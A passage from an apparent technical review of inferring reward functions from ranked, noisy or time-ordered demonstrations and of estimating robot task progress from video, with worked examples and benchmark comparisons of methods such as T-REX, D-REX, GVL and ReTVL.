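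With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. This was striking in 2019, when the leading imitation methods mostly failed to match even the average demonstration. But a high score doesn't prove that the inferred reward was right. In Q\*bert, predicted and true returns matched poorly on playthroughs that were better than the demonstrations. The agent got its enormous score by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

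In Pong, the fitted reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Every demonstrator lost, and the better ones presumably lost more slowly, so a reward for prolonging the game fits the ranking well. It is still the wrong objective, because it would give an agent that could win quickly no reason to do so.

Hero, a maze game in which the player also blows up walls and rescues people, is the one complete failure. T-REX also scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, where the demonstrations came from human novices and the best of them scored 2,600. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes both failures to the difficulty of the tasks and of comparing different sections of a long game. For example, a clip of someone crossing the first room differs from a clip of someone fighting in the fifth in many ways unrelated to skill.

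### How many wrong pairs are too many?

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect performance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible. They took a correct ranking of nine trajectories and randomly swapped neighbours. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs, or about five of 36, were in the wrong order. These errors were fairly mild, because swapping neighbours mostly misorders trajectories of similar quality.

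The crowd workers made more errors than that in every game except Breakout and, narrowly, Space Invaders, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In Beam Rider, the workers ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly, yet T-REX scored slightly higher than it did with the true ranking.

The rule about clips may explain this. The clip from the playthrough labeled "better" starts no earlier than the other clip, even when the label is wrong, so the network is still trained to treat later as better. Enduro, a racing game, was the only game without the rule, because short clips had not worked there and Brown and colleagues trained on whole playthroughs instead. It was also the only game in which crowd rankings turned a success into a total failure. This evidence is only suggestive, since Enduro also had the least accurate rankings.

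### Training order as the ranking

In the last experiment, Brown and colleagues dropped the rankings and instead sorted the trajectories of three simulated robots by when in training PPO had produced them. The robots were Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The experiment had eight stages with demonstrations of different quality.

Sorting attempts by time worked about as well as using the true ranking on most stages. The robot's distance was within 13% of the true-ranking result on five of the eight stages and about 30% lower on two Hopper stages. On the second Ant stage, T-REX failed even with the true ranking. The robot covered 7.3 units with the true ranking and 1.3 with time sorting, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. On the other seven stages, the robot trained on time-sorted attempts went further than the best demonstration.

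But this learner was an algorithm trained on the true reward, and it was mostly improving. The experiment shows that T-REX can handle temporary declines when the overall trend is upward. It is weak evidence about people, because doing the right thing can make them perform worse for weeks.

Consider someone who types quickly with two fingers and decides to learn to touch-type. They want to type fast and have no other aim. They take a speed test every week:

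| Week | Style | Words per minute | Earlier weeks that were actually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two fingers | 40 | – |
| 2 | ten fingers | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | ten fingers | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | ten fingers | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | ten fingers | 45 | 0 |
| 6 | ten fingers | 60 | 0 |

Sorting by date gets 4 of the 15 pairs wrong, or 27%. Three of the four errors involve week 1, the only week with the old style.

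Suppose the observer fits a reward with two parts, one for speed and a bonus for using ten fingers. The true reward, which has no bonus, agrees with 11 of the 15 labels. A reward with a bonus worth more than 20 words per minute agrees with 14, because it puts week 1 last and leaves only weeks 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Increasing the bonus always lowers the loss, since the bonus affects only the five pairs that include week 1, and the ten-finger week is labelled "better" in all five. The observer therefore concludes that the person cares about how they place their fingers. A machine with this reward, choosing on the person's behalf, would pick typing 45 words per minute with ten fingers over 60 with two.

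More data would lower the error rate without fixing the problem. If the typist keeps improving, the share of wrong pairs drops below 15% by week 8, but every new week adds another pair in which ten-finger typing ranks above two-finger typing. Stopping after three weeks is worse, because all three pairs are wrong and a reward for typing slowly fits them perfectly.

Random swaps between neighbours don't do this, because they have no common feature for the network to learn. So we can't infer from a 15% tolerance for random errors how well the network would tolerate the errors of a learner who changes technique. One alternative is to model the learning process, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, so that early choices count as weaker evidence than late ones.

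### Noise in place of time

If nobody has ranked the demonstrations and their dates are unknown, a program can generate worse attempts itself. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced a method for this called D-REX. It trains a clone of the demonstrator by behaviour cloning, then makes the clone act at random for a fraction ε of its moves. D-REX ranks trajectories with more noise lower, and T-REX then infers a reward function from the ranking. For the Atari games, ε was set to 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 trajectories at each level.

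The monotonic progress assumption is back in another form, with falling noise in place of passing time. It has the advantage that the experimenter controls the noise. The supporting argument counts mistakes. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are many actions to choose from, the expected number of mistakes in T moves is

$$T\,\big(1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

With T = 100 and β = 0.6, the clone makes 40 mistakes without noise, 70 with half its moves random and 100 with all of them random. But the formula treats β as the same in every state and ignores how serious each mistake is. Brown and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much worse than an expert the clone can be. This limit rises with noise, but that doesn't prove the clone actually gets worse.

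In their measurements on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall almost steadily as they added noise, except at the very lowest noise levels. They found that most of the Atari games needed some noise, because a clone with none tends to get stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may lose the ball and never launch a new one. Likewise, in the corridor with the locked door, a clone that walks to the door and waits there never finishes, while one that takes some random steps will occasionally wander back to the key.

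The paper also gives a condition under which an agent is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let J\* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's average return, both under the true reward. Then it is enough that

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε_R is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from optimal, in terms of the features that the reward depends on. The condition requires a bad enough demonstrator, an accurate enough learned reward and good enough training. Suppose γ = 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, so that no return exceeds 100. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.05, the demonstrator has to fall more than 10 points short of the best return, even if ε_Φ is zero. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, so it is more useful for explaining success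 than for predicting it.

Rankings help by reducing ε_R. Under idealized assumptions, Brown and colleagues show that each random comparison halves the set of candidate rewards, so seven comparisons eliminate 99% of the wrong ones. This result requires the comparisons to be correct. If a program treated each comparison as a strict constraint, a single wrong one would eliminate the true reward. With the cross-entropy loss, a wrong comparison only makes the true reward less likely.

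D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. D-REX relied on two further assumptions about progress. It used the same rule about clip starting times as T-REX, and it included some trajectories in which the player did nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these, the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen, collecting a small reward for staying alive.

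Brown and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every time step to check how much of D-REX's success came from staying alive. That agent beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, with about three quarters of the D-REX score in each. It scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. So D-REX learned more than survival, but the first three games are a lenient test of whether a method has inferred the objective, because rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration.

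### How much worse is more noise?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accept that more noise is worse but object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and throws away their size. Take three trajectories with returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least noise to most, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The loss penalizes a small gap between r₁ and r₂ exactly as much as a small gap between r₂ and r₃, so it is lowest when the gaps are equal:

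$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

Placing the middle trajectory's return halfway between the other two may be about right when the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100%. With levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, the middle trajectory is almost as good as the first, but the loss still pushes its return towards the midpoint. The problem is somewhat smaller than the theorem implies, because a real network can't set each return separately. A trajectory with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so the network has to give them similar returns.

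Chen and colleagues then measured how performance really depends on noise, using well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. A typical curve is flat at first, then drops, then flattens out again. They describe it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + \exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

where η is the noise level. The curve fitted the measurements with an average R² of 0.996 (1 would be perfect), against 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes.

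Their own method, SSRR, begins with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a rough reward and a policy together from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores as a function of noise level. It then trains a new reward so that each trajectory's return matches the sigmoid's value at its noise level. An extra step, Noisy-AIRL, also adds noise during the first stage to make the rough reward more reliable on bad behaviour.

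Agents trained with SSRR earned between 2.6 and 3.4 times the demonstrators' average return on three simulated robots, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. Chen and colleagues also tried each way of fitting the reward on each kind of data, which makes it possible to see where the gain came from. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards:

| Robot | Ranking, cloned data (D-REX) | Ranking, Noisy-AIRL data | Sigmoid, cloned data | Sigmoid, Noisy-AIRL data (SSRR) |
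|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, nearly all the improvement came from the better data, and the sigmoid was useless without it. On Ant, combining the new data with the sigmoid mattered, since the data made the ranking method much worse and the sigmoid method much better. The objection to equal spacing is therefore correct, but it explains only part of why SSRR does better.

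SSRR also worked on a real robot arm that learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human demonstrations. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations. SSRR corrects how far performance falls between two noise levels, but because a sigmoid only moves in one direction, it cannot represent a clone that improves with a little noise and then gets worse.

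### Doing without an order

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that the assumption of steady decline may fail in more complex domains. They also point out that D-REX creates differences in quality artificially, although real data sets often contain demonstrators of very different skill, and that both T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the agent. The agent may then reach states that appear in no demonstration, where the reward is unreliable.

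LEOS-IL uses the differences between demonstrators. It assumes that each one mixes good and bad actions in some proportion. Suppose Ann acts well 90% of the time and Bob 10%, and both supply the same amount of data. A good action then has a 90% chance of having come from Ann, and a bad one has a 10% chance. A classifier that learns to guess who performed an action therefore indirectly learns to tell good actions from bad ones. Because the proportions are unknown, the program starts with random guesses for them, scores the actions, uses the scores to update the proportions, and repeats.

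The data would look the same if Bob were the expert and Ann the beginner. To resolve this, T-REX uses training order, D-REX uses noise, and Pan and colleagues ask a human expert whether a handful of actions are good. They used five questions and found that one worked about as well. The score then serves as the reward for training an agent, and the program keeps correcting the score as the agent reaches new states.

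With six simulated demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL scored 2 to 3.5 times as high as the best competing method on four robot tasks. It also scored highest when the shares were only 5% to 15%, although it then overestimated every demonstrator's skill. But Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing actions from one good policy and one bad one, exactly as the method assumes, and they did not compare it with T-REX or D-REX. Their criticism of the steady-decline assumption is reasonable, but these experiments don't test it.

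In principle, LEOS-IL could treat each attempt by a single learner as a separate demonstrator, which would let the estimated skill fall as well as rise. Its assumption that all the attempts share the same kind of bad action would be harder to meet, because learners' mistakes change as they learn. For example, Brown and colleagues saw HalfCheetah crawl first and only later try to walk upright as it learned to run.

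*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be. If someone states that one demonstrator is within 5% of the best possible return and another within 20%, the method keeps every reward function consistent with both statements. This also works when two demonstrators are equally good at different things and a ranking can't separate them. Kim and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to rankings can remain wrong by a fixed amount even when the demonstrators, taken together, come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. However, someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. For the typist, a generous limit on week 3 would keep speed as a candidate, whereas sorting by date counts that week as an improvement on week 1.

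## How does elapsed time become a reward in models trained on video?

Sorting by date requires several attempts from the same learner, but the frames of a single video are already in order. If later frames are assumed to be better, each frame's timestamp can serve as its label. This appeals to robotics researchers because videos of people at work are plentiful but don't include rewards or the commands a robot would need to do the same thing. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 1.3 million frames of people working in their kitchens, using only each frame's position in its video as a label.

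### From timestamps to labels

The simplest method is to train a network to output the elapsed-time label, t/T. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network that monitors a robot's progress. The robot plans its movements in batches, and if the progress estimate rises too slowly, the robot discards the rest of the batch and plans again. On an easy real-robot task, the monitor cut the number of planning calls by 26.9% without lowering the success rate. On the hardest task, the success rate rose from 50% to 63.3%, but this is a difference of only four successes, with 30 trials for each method.

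A t/T label depends on the demonstrator's speed as well as on the state of the task. If an operator grasps a cup five seconds into a ten-second video, the grasp gets a label of 0.5. If another operator waits ten seconds and then does the same thing, the grasp gets a label of 15/20 = 0.75.

Ranking the frames mostly avoids this problem, because a pause doesn't change which of two events came first. Rank2Reward, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give later frames higher scores. It combines this ranking with a classifier that distinguishes the expert's frames from the learner's. Ayalew and colleagues object that it needs a separate model for each task. Rank2Reward also still assumes that later frames are better, so if someone drops the cup, the frame after the drop has to outrank the one before it.

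PROGRESSOR uses one model for all tasks by measuring progress relative to a start and a goal. It takes three frames from a video, numbered i, j and g in order of time, and labels the middle one

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

With a start at frame 100 and a goal at frame 200, frame 125 gets a progress value of 0.25. The network outputs a normal distribution over progress instead of a single number, so it can return a wide distribution when the camera moves or the person repeats a movement. The reward is the distribution's mean minus 0.4 times its entropy. Wider distributions have higher entropy, so an agent gets a lower reward in states where its progress is unclear.

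Ayalew and colleagues assume that "the values of states in optimal policies increase monotonically towards task completion". The biscuit on the way to the sink is a counterexample, though the assumption is much safer for a robot arm penalised only for the time it takes. They list the assumption as a limitation and suggest replacing it with a model that allows several progress values for one frame or recognises cycles.

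They also had to deal with states that appear in no expert video, where the network's estimates are unreliable. While the agent practises, they keep training the network to output 0.9 times its current estimate on the agent's own frames, and the usual labels on the expert's. This helped on several simulated tasks, but on one that only required reaching a target, the agent's return fell later in training. They suspect that the correction kept lowering the reward even though the agent was already succeeding. It would presumably also lower the reward for a good recovery from a mistake if no expert video contained one.

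A network trained on time labels still doesn't have to give a high score to whatever comes last. In real-robot tests, Ayalew and colleagues mixed 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations of each of four tasks and used the estimated progress to weight the actions for imitation. On average, this worked better than using weights from three other reward models. In some failures, the gripper missed a drawer handle by a few centimetres. The network had learned from timestamps, but here it estimated progress from images, and a closed drawer doesn't look like the goal.

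Zhang and colleagues report in a July 2026 survey that time labels are still very common. They object that the labels encourage smoothly rising estimates, while real progress may jump when a subgoal is complete and stay flat during a search or a careful alignment. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of 114 robot reward models, describes time labels as valid on successful demonstrations, which make up most of the data in large robot data sets. Many newer methods keep these labels but add examples in which progress falls, such as reversed clips, simulated failures or annotated retries.

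### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can estimate progress without training on progress labels. In 2024, Ma and colleagues proposed a method for this called Generative Value Learning (GVL). They give the model a description of the task and the frames of a video, and ask it what percentage of the task is complete in each frame.

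When the frames were in their original order, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, however well or badly the robot performed. Successful and failed attempts therefore received largely the same scores. This is probably because such models learn from videos whose frames are in order, so they can use the order as a cue and produce plausible rising percentages without assessing the task.

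GVL therefore samples 30 frames from the video, shuffles them and tells the model which one came first. Without that information, the direction of time may be impossible to recover, because a video of someone opening a drawer looks like a reversed video of someone closing it. The model then estimates the percentage of the task completed in each shuffled frame in turn, with its earlier answers still in the context. GVL puts these percentages back in chronological order.

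When Ma and colleagues asked the model about each frame separately, instead of giving it all the frames together, its estimates had almost no relation to the frames' true order.

Shuffling the frames removes their order as a cue, but elapsed time still enters the method in two ways. The prompt can include example videos with progress labels, which are t/T because Ma and colleagues define an expert's value that way. Ma and colleagues also judge the model's answers by how well they recover the original order.

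### A retreat in five frames

Their measure is Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-corr}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big) = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

Here d_t is the difference between a frame's position in time and the rank of its predicted value. The second formula applies when no two values are equal. VOC is 1 if the values put the frames in exact chronological order, −1 if they put them in exact reverse order, and about 0 if they are unrelated to the frames' order.

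Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a stack, drops it once, and succeeds on the second try. A model estimates its progress accurately in five frames:

| Frame | Scene | Estimate (%) | Rank of estimate | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm reaches for the bowl | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | gripper holds the bowl | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | bowl is above the stack | 70 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | bowl lies upside down on the table | 20 | 2 | 4 |
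| 5 | bowl is on the stack | 90 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A model that missed the drop and output 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would score a perfect 1, and so would elapsed time alone.

VOC also doesn't measure how far the robot got. If a robot moves a block steadily halfway to its target, and the estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the score is again 1.

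### One measure for models and data

Ma and colleagues use VOC in two ways. They treat a high score on expert videos as a sign of a good model and then, assuming the model is good, treat a low score as a sign of poor data. Both uses assume that progress never reverses in a good demonstration. If the expert set includes the bowl clip, an accurate model scores lower because it registers the drop. If the clip is in the data being inspected, the drop lowers the demonstration's score, even though the demonstration shows a successful recovery.

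Ma and colleagues scored a number of robot data sets this way. RT-1, which human operators recorded with fairly fixed cameras, averaged 0.74. DROID, a large collection of household tasks, averaged −0.01. When they inspected its low-scoring videos, they found many in which the camera hardly showed the arm or the objects. Those videos scored low because of the view, so their scores don't measure how well the operators worked. RoboNet, which contains a lot of automatic and random motion, averaged −0.85. They attribute this to a lack of smooth temporal structure, but that should produce a score near zero. A score of −0.85 means the model put the frames in nearly the reverse order, which needs another explanation.

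Some evidence for VOC doesn't depend on this circular reasoning. On six simulated tasks with known outcomes, counting a video as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5 was correct 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly. Failed attempts had scores spread fairly evenly from −1 to 1, so roughly a quarter of them would pass the cutoff. On seven real-robot tasks, Ma and colleagues used GVL's estimates to weight the actions for imitation. Success rose on four tasks, all with an average VOC above 0.4, and fell on the two tasks with an average below 0.2. With ten trials per task, this is only suggestive, but VOC does seem to provide useful information when demonstrations are short and mostly smooth. Ma and colleagues warn that it is less suitable for tasks like wiping and stirring, because their frames have no unique order.

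The clearest sign of what VOC misses comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested 27 evaluators along with a control that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time. The control's VOC was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, and it detected no setbacks at all. (They used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, which makes no difference for a clock.)

### Playing the video backwards

Reversing the video is an easy way to separate progress from elapsed time. The frames then show the task being undone, so the progress estimates should fall as the video plays. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the BAAI RoboBrain Team, reports this as reverse VOC, where 100 means that the estimates fall in exactly the right order and −100 is what a model that always predicted an increase would get.

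In January 2026, the general models scored much lower on reversed video than on forward video. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 98.42 forward and 76.31 in reverse, while GPT-5.2 scored 96.97 and 19.19. Gemini's reverse scores on the other five data sets were lower, between 34 and 59. All these scores are well above −100, so the models did use the images, but they were strongly biased towards reporting progress.

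RoboBrain 2.5 itself scored between 81 and 100 in reverse. Its labels also come largely from time. People mark keyframes that divide a demonstration into subtasks, every subtask gets an equal share of the progress, and progress rises evenly between keyframes. But training includes pairs of frames in both orders. For a step forward, the label is the fraction of the remaining work completed, so moving from 0.6 to 0.8 gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. For a step back, it is the fraction of the completed work lost, so returning from 0.8 to 0.6 gets −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. The test closely resembles this training, which makes the good reverse scores less surprising.

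*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test in its benchmark of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. The test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards without a break, and calculates the rank correlation for each half, counting falling estimates as correct in the second. Cycle-VOC is the average of the two correlations. The benchmark also includes Memory-VOC, which is ordinary VOC on long tasks where the robot keeps returning to similar-looking scenes. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and the first row follows from the definitions.

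| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.40 | 43.00 | 81.77 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.25 | 88.52 | 52.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 |

TOPReward scores a video by the probability that a vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. If its score on the forward half was about the same as its VOC, it must have averaged about −43 on the reverse half, so its estimates mostly kept rising while the robot undid its work. Robometer, whose training includes rewound videos, handles the reversal well but does very badly when scenes repeat. Its estimates seem to depend mainly on the current scene, the same weakness that led the predictor in the key-and-door corridor to the locked door. A model that only tracked elapsed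 time would score 100 on Memory-VOC, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a model tracks progress.

GPT-6.1 Sol did well on all three tests. Liu and colleagues had instructed it to keep counting completed work and to lower its progress estimate after a setback. The data and prompts differ from those in the January tests, but the best general models no longer typically fail on reversed video.

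### Setbacks in forward time

Reversed video shows setbacks unrealistically, because a bowl that slips out of a gripper falls rather than retracing its path to the table. Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded robots making the same initial mistake and then ignoring it, correcting it, or trying and failing to correct it. A model passes a recording only if its progress estimates move in the right direction at every stage. A model that only tracked elapsed time would pass none, since its estimates would always rise and the first stage requires a fall. Guessing each direction at random would pass about 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 32.5%, Robometer 24.8% and RoboReward-8B 2.6%. The highest score, 38.75%, came from a model that was given a demonstration of the task for comparison.

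Liang and colleagues found similar results on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and about nine in ten of these changes were improvements. GPT-6.1 Sol, given whole videos in order, had a VOC of 0.898 but detected only 24% of the setbacks. RoboReward-4B had a VOC of 0.807 and detected 4%. In one video, a robot meant to reshelve books knocked over the shelf. Of the nine evaluators whose scores are shown for this video, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

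In many of these videos, progress fell at some point or the task was left unfinished. Nearly two thirds of the evaluators gave most such videos scores that followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task.

In the same tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 20% of the setbacks when it saw the frames in order, and 69% of the setbacks it reported were real. With GVL's shuffled frames, it caught 42%, but only 17% of its reports were real. A current model no longer predicts rising progress for every video, even with frames in order, and shuffling now mainly reduces missed setbacks while adding false alarms.

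The best evaluators' final scores are good enough for filtering data, since they picked out the most complete of several attempts at least three quarters of the time. Training a robot on the score at every step is riskier, because the robot may learn to seek out the situations in which the score rises but the task doesn't advance.

### A video that undoes itself

Ye and colleagues tested when time labels stop working. They took demonstrations of fetching drinks, an easy task on which their progress monitor normally trains well. They added a reversed copy of each video to its end, then labelled the whole sequence from 0 to 1 as usual. Every scene therefore appeared twice, with two labels that added up to 1. For example, the scene a tenth of the way through the combined video was labelled both 0.1 and 0.9.

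As in the corridor, the best guess from the image alone is the average label, here 0.5 for every frame. The monitor didn't learn even this, and its predictions were erratic and uncorrelated with the labels. It also received the step number, which it could in principle have used to fit the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that the monitor normally relies on what the scene looks like. This is plausible, but a failed training run on one artificial task is fairly weak evidence about how the monitor works when training succeeds.

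They conclude that time labels are valid if and only if progress rises throughout the demonstration and no scene looks like an earlier one. For repetitive or symmetric tasks, they suggest giving each phase its own labels from 0 to 1, or basing the labels on the meaning of each stage.

The experiment mainly tests the requirement that scenes don't repeat, because repeated scenes get contradictory labels, which cause a visible failure to learn. When progress falls but every scene is distinct, training can go smoothly and still produce the wrong reward. In the bowl clip, t/T gives 0.6 to the bowl above the stack and 0.8 to the bowl upside down on the table. The two scenes look very different, so a network can easily learn both labels.

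## What happens when the demonstrator backtracks and tries again?

When a robot operator picks up a fallen bowl and starts again, the second try is evidence that the first one went wrong. Labels based on elapsed time lose this evidence because they only rise. In June 2026, Qin and colleagues introduced ReTVL (Retry-Supervised Value Learning), which uses retries to teach a progress model where its estimate should fall.

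Retries are more common when a trained policy controls the robot than when a person does. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 robot episodes with every mistake marked. When people steered the robot, mistakes occurred in 18 of 1,953 parcel-handling episodes and 66 of 959 episodes of scanning medicine bottles. When a trained policy ran the robot and a person stepped in to correct it, 179 of 244 episodes contained a mistake. Ignoring retries therefore matters little for skilled demonstrations but is a serious problem for data from robots that are still learning.

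### Marking the turn

For ReTVL, a person watches each demonstration and marks one keypoint per retry, the moment when the correction starts. In the bowl clip, this is when the gripper turns back towards the fallen bowl. The person doesn't mark when the mistake began or when the recovery was complete, because people disagree more about those moments. Three annotators' keypoints differed by 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake and 0.66 for the end of the recovery. Marking the keypoints took about 43 seconds per demonstration.

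ReTVL processes five frames per second and sorts those around the keypoint into three windows. The near window extends 0.2 seconds to either side, the before window runs from 2.4 to 0.4 seconds before the keypoint, and the after window runs from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds after it. The training program then draws pairs of frames. A frame from the before or after window should have a higher value than a near frame, and of two frames on the same side, the one further from the keypoint should have the higher value. Training on these pairs pushes the estimate down towards the keypoint and up again afterwards, without anyone specifying how far it should fall.

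The loss for a pair is the Bradley–Terry loss again, applied to two moments of the same trajectory:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \,\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(V_+ - V_-)/0.1\big)}$$

V₊ is the estimate for the frame that should rank higher, and V₋ is the estimate for the other frame. Suppose a model outputs 0.60 one second before the keypoint and 0.65 at the keypoint, as a model trained on elapsed time might. The loss before weighting is 0.97. If the model instead output 0.45 at the keypoint, the loss would be 0.20. The weight w falls from 0.43 when the higher-ranked frame is one second from the keypoint to 0.14 when it is 2.4 seconds away, because more distant frames are less certain to belong to the same mistake.

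Outside these windows, frames from successful demonstrations keep their t/T labels, so ReTVL still assumes monotonic progress except for about five seconds around each retry. This is a problem when recovery is slow. Suppose an operator holds a bowl above the stack 10 seconds into a 40-second demonstration, drops it, and needs 20 seconds to get it back to the same place. The model learns that the fall was a setback, but the label still rises from 0.25 to 0.75 between the two moments, as if the operator had completed half the task.

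### A near-perfect score that misses the mistakes

Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm: picking up a spoon, stacking three blocks, folding a towel, and putting an object in a drawer. For each task, they trained the value model on 30 labelled demonstrations and tested it on 20 others. The 120 training demonstrations contained 104 retries.

The table compares ReTVL with three other models. The last two columns give the share of retries in which the estimate at the keypoint was lower than the average estimate over the one second before or after it. The first row follows from the definitions.

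| Model | VOC, clean successes only | Higher before the keypoint | Higher after the keypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer has the best VOC of the four models but is the worst at detecting that something has gone wrong. Both can be true because Qin and colleagues computed VOC only on successful demonstrations without retries. The last column is easy to do well on, since a model that only tracked elapsed time would get it right every time.

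Robometer's training helps explain this weakness. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on over a million trajectories, with t/T labels for expert demonstrations. They also trained it to pick the better of two videos, so that it could learn from failed attempts without a label for every frame. To simulate setbacks, they reversed parts of expert videos and gave the reversed frames falling labels. But a badly aimed grasp doesn't look like a good grasp in reverse, because the gripper still moves forward, just a centimetre off target. Comparing whole videos doesn't help much either, because it shows which attempt was worse but not when it went wrong.

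The comparison between 8.6% and 74.0% still somewhat favors ReTVL. Robometer is a general model, while ReTVL started from Robometer's weights and was trained on the test tasks with a loss that targets this ordering. RECAP-Value is a fairer comparison. It started from the same weights but learned to predict how far each moment was from success, and it reached 29.6%.

Qin and colleagues also tried adding a dip to the progress labels around each retry and training the model to reproduce the curve, but this reached only 48.6%. They suspect that the model fitted the numbers without learning what a mistake looks like. The improvement seems to come from comparing pairs of frames, not just from the extra annotation.

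The estimates were then used to weight actions for imitation, on separate sets of 80 to 200 demonstrations per task. Over 20 trials on each of four tasks, plain imitation succeeded 33 times out of 80 (41%), imitation with RECAP-Value weights 50 times (63%), and imitation with ReTVL weights 64 times (80%). ReTVL beat RECAP-Value on all four tasks, though its lead on any single task was only three or four successes, which could easily be luck. Repeated trials of one trained policy also don't measure how much the result would vary if the policy were trained again.

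The weights suggest why ReTVL helped. In the test demonstrations, ReTVL gave actions that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 under RECAP-Value. It gave recovery actions an average of 0.64, compared with 0.44. ReTVL therefore downweighted mistakes without discarding the recoveries near them, which a robot needs to learn so that it can continue after a mistake.

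These results cover only mistakes with a quick, local correction. Qin and colleagues excluded long detours such as grasping the wrong object, collisions, corrections that didn't help, and objects that fell out of reach.

### How far should progress fall?

ReTVL does not determine how deep the dip should be. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the depth from other demonstrations, without human labels. Similar states occur in many demonstrations but at different times, so the average of those times is a better guide to progress than any one of them. For each frame, the method finds the most similar frame in every other demonstration. It keeps the match if the images are similar enough and the two time labels differ by at most 0.3. It then replaces the frame's label with the average label of the matches it kept.

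For example, a robot's grip might slip 60% of the way through a shirt-folding demonstration, wrinkling the cloth again. If equally wrinkled shirts appear at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 in three other demonstrations, the frame's new label is 0.40.

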